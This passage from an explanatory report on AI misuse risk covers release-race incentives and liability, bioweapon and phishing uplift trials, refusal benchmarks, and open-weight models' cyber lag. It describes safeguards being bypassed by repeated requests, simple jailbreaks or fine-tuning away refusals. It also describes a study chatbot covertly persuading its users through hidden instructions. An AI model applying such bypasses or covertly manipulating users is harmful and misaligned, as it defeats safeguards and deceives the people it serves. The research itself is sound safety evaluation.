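One developer's loss of 15 is not a loss to society, because the other developer gains it. A non-profit might not count it as a loss either if it thought its rival was equally responsible. It would count it if it believed that its own influence did more good than its rival's, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues mean by enmity. A well-meaning developer can therefore hurry because it sincerely believes its rival is reckless.

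In the last row, criminals can already use the rival's product, so the non-profit protects fewer people by delaying. Two non-profits could therefore both release immediately because each expects the other to, even though both would prefer that they both wait two months.

With no rival, the firm would not wait at all if it bore less than 25% of the harm, and it would wait the full two months if it bore more than 50%. The example assumes that the firm loses the whole 10 when people can't use its product, but firms usually collect only part of the value their customers get. If this one collected half, a month's delay would cost it 5, and it would wait two months even if it bore only 30% of the harm. If it collected a fifth, it would wait three months, which is longer than is best for society. So a profit-seeking monopolist releases too early only if its share of the harm is small enough compared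 with its share of the benefit. That seems likely for most misuse, since customers pay the developer and victims usually can't, but it does not follow from the profit motive alone.

### When profit is a reason for care

Firms can lose money by releasing something dangerous. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, lists the ways this can happen. Customers who know a product is unsafe will pay less for it or buy another. Accidents damage a firm's reputation, which matters most to a firm that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. Victims may sue, and governments may respond with burdensome rules. Each of these raises the share of the harm that the firm bears, and in the example a high enough share made the lone firm behave just as society would want.

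On this view, competition can sometimes encourage safety, because customers can punish a careless company more easily when they can switch to a competitor. Askell and colleagues think a company able to keep out all competitors would still have some market incentives for safety, but weaker ones.

These incentives do more to prevent product defects than misuse. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't leak its customers' data, but it gains little if the chatbot also refuses to help a stranger write scam emails. Some paying customers are criminals who would prefer weaker safeguards. Reputation helps only when the public can connect the harm to a particular developer, and the victim of a scam seldom knows which model wrote the message. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which Microsoft warned people could use to violate privacy or suppress political speech. Microsoft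 asked for regulation. Without regulation or liability, Askell and colleagues point out, a company might find that safeguards against such uses cost more than they earn, even if it would rather build them.

Liability could hold developers responsible for harm to people who aren't their customers, which customers' choices mostly don't do. But a company can't pay more than it has, so a firm worth 10 billion dollars that contributed to 100 billion dollars of damage could pay at most a tenth of it. Insurance might cover more, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are also hard to trace to one company.

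The law may also treat misuse differently from other harms. *Liability for Misuse of Models* discusses a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball to give AI developers a safe harbour, which would protect them from some lawsuits. Developers would remain liable if a model escaped their control and defrauded people, and for harm from their own use of their models. A safe harbour that covered misuse by customers would remove one of the main ways the profit motive could make developers more careful. Liability that falls on the bank, as in Gans's model, does not slow the developer down.

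The software industry gives some reason to doubt that the market will fix this by itself. Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical difficulty does. In a passage reprinted in *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), he and Tyler Moore later called releasing software on Tuesday and getting it right by version 3 "perfectly rational behaviour" in many markets. Their explanation is that the industry's economics give software writers little reason to use the better tools and training they have.

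Profit and competition need not lead to reckless releases. Drug companies seek profit and gain a lot by being first, yet they don't generally race to sell untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. The comparison is less encouraging for AI misuse. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and they or their doctors can choose another. Because the victims of AI misuse are often not customers, preventing it depends more on regulators and courts.

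### Agreeing to wait

Rivals in a race may all prefer to go slower. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2. If both took every precaution, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. But the leader can't take full precautions unless it trusts the other team not to overtake it. At an enmity of 1, the second team gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to agree to slow down.

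Askell and colleagues analyse when such an agreement can hold. Let $a$ be a developer's payoff if both developers are careful, $b$ if it alone is careful, $c$ if it alone is careless, and $d$ if both are careless. (These letters have nothing to do with the ones used earlier.) If it believes that the other will be careful with probability $p$, it should be careful too when

$$p\,a + (1 - p)\,b > p\,c + (1 - p)\,d.$$

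Developers are therefore more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more if both are careful, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by being careless alone, or lose more if both are careless.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the payoffs are 10 if both developers wait, 0 for waiting alone, 8 for releasing early alone and 4 if both release early. A developer should wait if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Now suppose the payoff for releasing early alone rises from 8 to 12, perhaps because the first product captures most of the market. Releasing early is then better whatever the other developer does, so no amount of trust is enough to justify waiting. But if the law imposed a liability of 3 on every early release, the payoffs for releasing early would fall to 9 and 1, and a developer should wait if it was more than half sure that the other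 would. Liability can therefore reduce the incentive to race as well as the externality, even when it covers only part of the harm.

Agreement and liability solve different parts of the problem in the earlier example. Two non-profits that agreed to wait together would both wait two months, because neither would lose ground to the other or have its delay undercut by the other's product. Two firms that each bore 30% of the harm would agree on only one month, the delay that suits them. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would act like the non-profit in the table. Without an agreement, it would wait one month if it had a rival, or not at all if the rival's product was already available to criminals.

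Askell and colleagues acknowledge that all of this depends on how valuable it is to be first. Late entrants can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer rules, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If so, developers have less reason to race than they may think. Competition in AI may also continue indefinitely, so that a developer that loses one round can recover in the next, and its rivals can reward or punish its earlier behaviour. This makes cooperation easier, so the single-round calculation is probably too pessimistic. But the threat of later punishment is unlikely to deter a developer that expects one round to be decisive because a sudden advance would put the winner years ahead.

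Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors because competition usually benefits customers, for example by lowering prices. Askell and colleagues distinguish agreeing on a minimum level of safety from agreeing to stop competing, since developers who share a safety minimum could still compete to build better products. An agreement to delay release is harder to classify because it may protect outsiders from misuse, but it also keeps a product from customers and relieves each company of pressure from its rival.

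Somebody also has to notice when a company breaks the agreement. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in the chemical industry and the American nuclear industry. The nuclear programme, which inspects power plants and shares good practice, has the better reputation, and they suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. Safety testing before an AI release would be difficult to check in the same way, because companies may disagree about how much testing is enough, and one that did too little may not have meant to break its promise.

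## Experiments on what AI access adds for malicious users

The models of disclosure and of racing both depend on the assumption that AI makes attackers more successful, and the success rates in the worked example of marginal risk were invented. To estimate real rates, researchers run uplift trials, in which they give AI to some volunteers but not others, set everyone the same task and compare the results. The volunteers without AI usually have internet access, because an attacker without AI would still have a search engine.

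Most uplift trials concern biological weapons, where one success could kill a great many people. Researchers cannot have participants make a real weapon, so they instead ask them to write a plan, answer test questions or do laboratory work with a harmless virus. The measured uplift depends heavily on which of these tasks they choose.

### Trials of written plans

Two trials from early 2024 found little effect. In one, the think tank RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The chatbots dated from summer 2023 and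 had their safeguards on, and refusals hindered the teams.

OpenAI's trial had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some had only the internet, and others also had a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both trials were small enough to miss a moderate effect, and they are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced the ones they tested.

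Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 found a larger effect from AI access. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic hired groups of 8 to 10 people and gave them up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues report that participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. The groups were so small that one or two unusually good participants could account for much of that difference. In trials with earlier versions of Claude, Anthropic had found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

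Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons, but it did not say that Opus 4 had reached that level. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic therefore added safeguards before selling the model because of an ambiguous result, which is some evidence against the idea that commercial developers always release first and test later. The case was unusual, though, since the Future of Life Institute assessed seven developers in mid-2025 and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

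### Test questions and laboratory work

Two larger studies appeared in February 2026. Both tested novices with AI models from mid-2025, but they reached very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and no AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one coding task each, with or without AI. Those with AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with the ordinary safeguards on. Those without AI could use the internet.

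AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large gain of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four question sets that experts had also answered, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

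In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks working in a laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

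Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish, and they calculate that with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

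The rest of the data shows signs of a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059 on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Their statistical model, which pooled all the tasks, estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

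Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) overestimated how well both groups would do, and by a larger margin for the AI group. On average, they had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

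*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a smaller laboratory study, had a similar result. It compared Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had an AI reasoning model with others who had only the internet. None had done laboratory biology before, and their task was to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. With ten participants, the pilot was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from chance.

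### Why laboratory gains are smaller

A novice can do well on a test question by copying what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models alone often scored higher than novices using them, and that the novices' answers often seemed to contain text written by a model. A large part of the measured uplift therefore came from novices passing on the model's answers, which they sometimes made worse. The model can't do the work in a laboratory, where the person has to handle the cells, keep them free of contamination and notice when they look unhealthy.

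Much of that skill is hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because videos show what a technique should look like. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so general discouragement is unlikely to explain the difference.

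Novices also have trouble spotting a model's mistakes. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, which an expert might have noticed. Anthropic reported the same pattern in September 2026 among people testing Claude Mythos 5.1. Those who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while the others included them in their plans.

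A trial that counts only finished projects can miss a real gain from AI when the projects have many steps. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 1%. If AI raises the chance at every step to 50%, the chance of finishing triples to about 3%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, that would mean roughly one success without AI and two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. But if AI leaves one very hard step unchanged, the whole project can't succeed more often than that step does. DNA assembly may have been such a step for mid-2025 models. If so, a model that handled it reliably could help novices much more.

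One result from the computer-based tasks suggests that much of the uplift came from finding and combining published information. On a long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 0.58 and the group with AI scored 0.53, a difference small enough to be chance. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less certain than the others, but it fits with them in suggesting that AI helps a novice most when the hard part is knowing what to read and what it means.

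### Trials of newer models

AI developers have since run several trials with 2026 models. Most of the reports come from system cards, which companies publish alongside new models. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June. Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased Amazon model in a study published in July. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a trial of Beam, the company's first open-weight model.

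| Trial | Participants and task | Comparison | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for a known virus | 12 with Mythos, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 with the internet only | Off for Mythos | Average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, out of 18 possible; significantly better than internet only; no complete protocol |
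| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Chemists with doctorates planned an attack with a novel chemical agent | 7 with Mythos 5, 3 with the internet only | Off | Significant uplift, but plans faced unsolved problems |
| Gupta and colleagues, Amazon | 527 people with little relevant training wrote attack plans | Internet search | Before final safeguards | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Reflection AI, Beam | 20 people without scientific training planned the reconstruction of a pandemic virus | 10 with Beam, 10 with the Chinese open model Kimi K3 | Models' own refusals | Median score of zero in both groups |

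The Mythos Preview trial suggests that AI now helps trained biologists write better protocols, but the differences between models are hard to trust. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, while those using the newer Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Opus 4.6 was probably not worse. Each group had only ten people, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete its 16 hours of work, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. Anthropic adds that there would still be a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

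Amazon's study, by Gupta and colleagues, is by far the largest. Its participants had some technical education but had not completed a relevant degree. One group planned without AI, another planned with it, and a third wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the same measure improved significantly, and by at least a tenth of its scale, both when people used AI to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to revise one. This strict rule makes false positives unlikely, but smaller gains may still exist for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, where the study reports no material uplift. In chemistry, for instance, revising with AI improved the operational side of the plans.

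The same study gives a reason to distrust tests that look only at the quality of a model's answers. Experts rated the model's teaching as at least as good as a specialist's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon. Nearly all the participants received technical instructions, yet in most fields their plans were not materially better than those of people who used a search engine.

Reflection AI concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material help, but its trial can't fully support that because no group worked without AI. The trial does support the narrower claim that Beam adds little to what people could already get from another open model, which is what Reflection AI needed to test under its marginal-risk policy. However, Beam refuses more dangerous biology requests than Kimi K3 does. Some of its users' low scores may be due to those refusals, which anyone who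 downloads the model can remove with further training.

AI could also help attackers work faster, but these trials mostly hold time fixed. For Mythos 5, Anthropic tested a beneficial task, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Biologists paired with AI specialists produced strategies in 16 hours that expert graders thought would have taken 72.5 working days without AI. No group worked without AI, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate. Two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included plant disease specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with those specialists did slightly better. But graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart in either exercise, which suggests that the model supplied much of the missing expertise. An attacker with a biology degree could presumably benefit in the same way,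 at least in planning an attack.

### Scams and persuasion

Fraud consists largely of writing and talking to people, so an experiment can use nearly the real task. Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link, and "spear" phishing tailors the message to one person. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers and recorded who clicked. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts got 54%, as did emails that AI researched and wrote without help. When a person checked and improved the AI's work, 56% clicked. The researchers used commercial models with their normal safeguards on, and these were no serious obstacle.

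Each group had about 25 people, so the 54% click rates are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. The gap between generic and tailored emails is too large for this uncertainty to explain, but the study can't show that AI and human experts are equally good. The benefit of AI also depends on the criminal's skill. An expert mainly saves time, while someone who would otherwise have sent generic emails gets more than four times as many clicks and could tailor messages to thousands of people. These figures count clicks, which are only the first step in a fraud.

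Experiments on political persuasion are much larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, that compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations. The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can supply quickly. Experts who had practised with a coaching tool could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

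This design compares AI with skilled people, whereas an uplift trial compares a person with AI to the same person without it. The result suggests that someone with no talent for persuasion could use AI to argue better than a professional. Safeguards would have trouble preventing this, since arguing for a policy is usually legitimate and the model can't easily distinguish a campaign volunteer from a foreign intelligence service.

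The participants had agreed to a conversation, however, and most targets of a manipulation campaign haven't. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a less visible method in a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up. It shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from about zero to 0.069), or roughly 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points. The gap is smaller, about tenfold, on the study's own attitude index.

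The covert effect is about as large as that of campaign advertisements. The estimate covers everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot, even people who seldom discussed the policy with it, so a chatbot that raised the subject more often might have done more. A shift of 1 point could matter in a close election if a popular chatbot were used this way on millions of people. But only someone who controls the chatbot's instructions can do that, so the experiment is better evidence about misuse by a company, or by a government with power over one, than about what criminals gain when they buy a subscription. The larger danger from criminals is probably open conversation under a false identity, as in a romance or investment scam, which none of these persuasion experiments tested.

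### From volunteers to attackers

Volunteers differ from criminals in ways that could bias a trial in either direction. A terrorist may be more determined than a student on an hourly wage and may keep trying for years. Attackers can also get advice from other people, which the rules of Hong and colleagues' trial forbade. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and ready-made materials, and they did not have to hide from the police. An attacker would have to get the laboratory and materials before starting, without being caught, and AI might or might not help with those steps.

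Most trials choose novices because there are so many of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They are closer to what Shevlane and Dafoe called the "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use knowledge but not to discover it. Yet the laboratory trials have all used novices, and trained biologists have been tested only on written plans. No trial has measured how much AI helps trained people with laboratory work, although the danger may be greatest there.

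Averages can hide a few very capable users. In Reflection AI's trial, the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Eight of the other nine scored zero. With only ten people in the group, the trial can't show whether the high score was a fluke or whether a tenth of novices could do the same. That difference matters a lot for misuse, though it would be reasonable to ignore that person when comparing two products for ordinary customers.

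A small trial can miss an effect that AI has on only a few people. Suppose that AI makes one person in a hundred capable of serious harm and does not help the rest. A group of 77, like the one in the laboratory trial, would include no such person 46% of the time, and a group of ten would include none 90% of the time. A product with millions of users would reach many thousands of such people, though few of them would want to hurt anyone.

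Results also go out of date quickly. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the laboratory trial's senior researchers recalls that OpenAI's o3 was already beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities early in 2025. This prompted the trial. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models it had used were at least six months old, and the Mythos models came out soon afterwards. The best laboratory evidence therefore describes an earlier generation of models. No comparable trial shows whether the gap between written and practical work has narrowed since.

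### What the results mean for products on sale

Most of these trials deliberately removed the safeguards because, as Anthropic explains, refusals lower the scores and would hide what the model can do. Such a trial estimates $p_1$ in the earlier formula, the success rate with unrestricted help. The commercial product adds less, because its safeguards block a share $s$ of that help. For open or stolen weights, $s$ is close to zero. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards.

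When a malicious user queries a hosted model, the relevant uplift may come from a different model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 with filters that pass some biology requests to a less capable Claude model. A malicious user who triggers them loses the extra help of the newest model but may keep some of the help the older one provides. The filters also change after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced these switches by about 85% to stop the filters interfering with harmless questions, so a trial of the June product would no longer describe what customers get.

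Zhang and colleagues' study, which left the safeguards on, is less reassuring. Of the people who had AI, 89.6% showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, and the study concluded that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because the questions dealt with laboratory knowledge with both good and bad uses, and a model that answers them may still refuse a direct request for help with a weapon. But an attacker can ask for the same knowledge without mentioning a weapon, so for this sort of information, uplift with the safeguards on may be close to uplift with them off.

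After Amazon found that its model gave material uplift for radiological weapons, it trained the model against the kinds of help that had caused the uplift and updated its content filters. It repeated the test and released the model more widely only after finding that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A retest like this measures a system much closer to the one customers will use. The result still depends on how hard the volunteers try to get past the safeguards, and a real attacker may use a jailbreak that someone more skilled has already found.

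## Tests of safeguards and of how soon open models catch up

Safeguards on a hosted model reduce misuse only if they withstand people who try to get past them, and only while those people can't get the same help from another model. Researchers have tested the first condition by sending models harmful requests and grading the answers, which gives a rough estimate of $s$, the share of a model's help that its safeguards block. They have tested the second by measuring the open-weight lag, which limits how long a developer can keep a capability scarce by restricting its own model.

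### How often models refuse

In the 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested whether 27 models, 23 with open weights and four closed, would refuse to help with terrorism. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 ways it had listed to misuse AI for terrorism. Each prompt was a single question, with no jailbreak, follow-up or second try. Graders marked nearly 2,500 responses, judging whether each gave real help by comparing it with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time.

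Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway, so a test that counted warnings as refusals would make the models look much safer. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests in areas such as operational security and planning.

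The stated purpose of a request also made a large difference. The models complied 17% of the time when the user admitted wanting to cause harm. This rose to 42% when the user made the same request but claimed to be doing research, a claim that a terrorist can make as easily as a researcher can.

The overall figure averages models that behaved very differently. Two of the 27 were copies whose safety training other people had removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of prompts, those two produced 7% of the responses, so about a quarter of the other models' answers must have given real help. The average mostly describes open models, but the safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi. A developer can evidently train an open model to refuse well, as long as nobody alters it.

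A persistent user would get more help than these figures suggest, because the test allowed only one try. But Amazon's uplift trial showed that helpful answers don't always lead to better plans, let alone successful attacks.

Some hosted models have much stronger protection than this average. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways of getting past the safeguards of Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they tested only simple attacks, so the results don't show how Claude would fare against skilled ones. A jailbreak of Fable 5 showed that Claude's safeguards can fail too.

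Filters are also limited in subjects where good and bad uses look alike. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes cases of people using Claude to study new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic could not reliably tell what they intended. It concluded that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, which is a significant concession from a company that also sells to the general public.

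### What survives when the weights are published

Developers usually protect a model with several layers of safeguards. Baptista and Chen's Reuters report on the launch of GLM-5.3 lists systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with a downloaded copy, because they are part of the weights, and AISI says even these are often easy to reverse.

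Publishing a model also weakens the labels that identify AI-made content. Tse and colleagues explain that a company hosting an image generator can add a watermark to every picture, but people who run the model themselves can leave it out, which makes fake images harder to detect and trace.

Besides gaps in the training data, the main protection left is the cost of running the model. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to account for most misuse of the largest open models, because these models need a lot of computing power and expertise. But that barrier is lower than it looks, because other companies host open models and rent them out. AISI used such companies for its tests. These hosts can filter requests and ban customers, but a criminal can look for one that doesn't, and a criminal group with enough money could host a model with its safeguards removed and sell access.

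### How far behind open models are

AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models' cyber skills in July 2026. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. The easiest tasks suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest normally require more than ten years' experience.

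Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The lag was four months at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran longer tests, in which models attack simulated computer networks without human help. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on this result and the one from the short tasks. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

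The range applies to the best open model, and others can be further behind. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the most capable model even when it was new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it had only a few networks to test on. A model may also stall on a network because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

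Open models were much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so the real costs may differ. An attacker who can try many targets may prefer a cheap model to a slightly better one.

Safeguards hardly slowed the tests down. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would be harder than the tests for both open and closed models.

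Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 just before its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Models earn credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's computer.

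| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken as far as code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The difference in code execution matters most, because partial progress on an attack may be useless to a criminal. A score of 0 out of 41 doesn't mean that Kimi K3 can never achieve code execution, since a model that succeeded on 5% of attempts would still fail all 41 about one time in eight. In addition, all 41 flaws were in the same piece of software.

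Averages on the simulated network could also mislead in the other direction. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models without the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers face, to measure the most the models could do. The Chinese model Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. The assessment therefore compares the models' abilities, but a criminal choosing among them would also consider that the US models come with safeguards and Kimi K3 has almost no effective ones.

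In the earlier example, a guarded model raised attackers' success rate from 2% to 2.3%. A less capable open model that raised it to 3% would help criminals more. Open models may therefore add to misuse well before they match the best closed ones.

### The lag since July

In its July report, AISI warned that its estimate might not hold. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had been unusually large advances in April, and no open model had yet matched them. Several later measurements cover the newer open models.

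The first set concerns cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) used three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones.

Other measurements cover general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model with older American ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days from when a public closed model first reached a score on an index of many benchmarks to when an open model matched it.

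| Source | Ability | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Best available at the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

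AISI concluded in December that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held", which meant that open models had matched the spring's large advances after about the usual delay. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Anthropic had stronger models by then. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

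How far an open model lags in general ability is a poor guide to how far it lags in dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out, but it was far behind the best models at exploiting software flaws. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was four months behind in cyber skills and six months behind in general ability. To know how long a restriction will work, a developer has to measure the lag in the specific ability it restricts.

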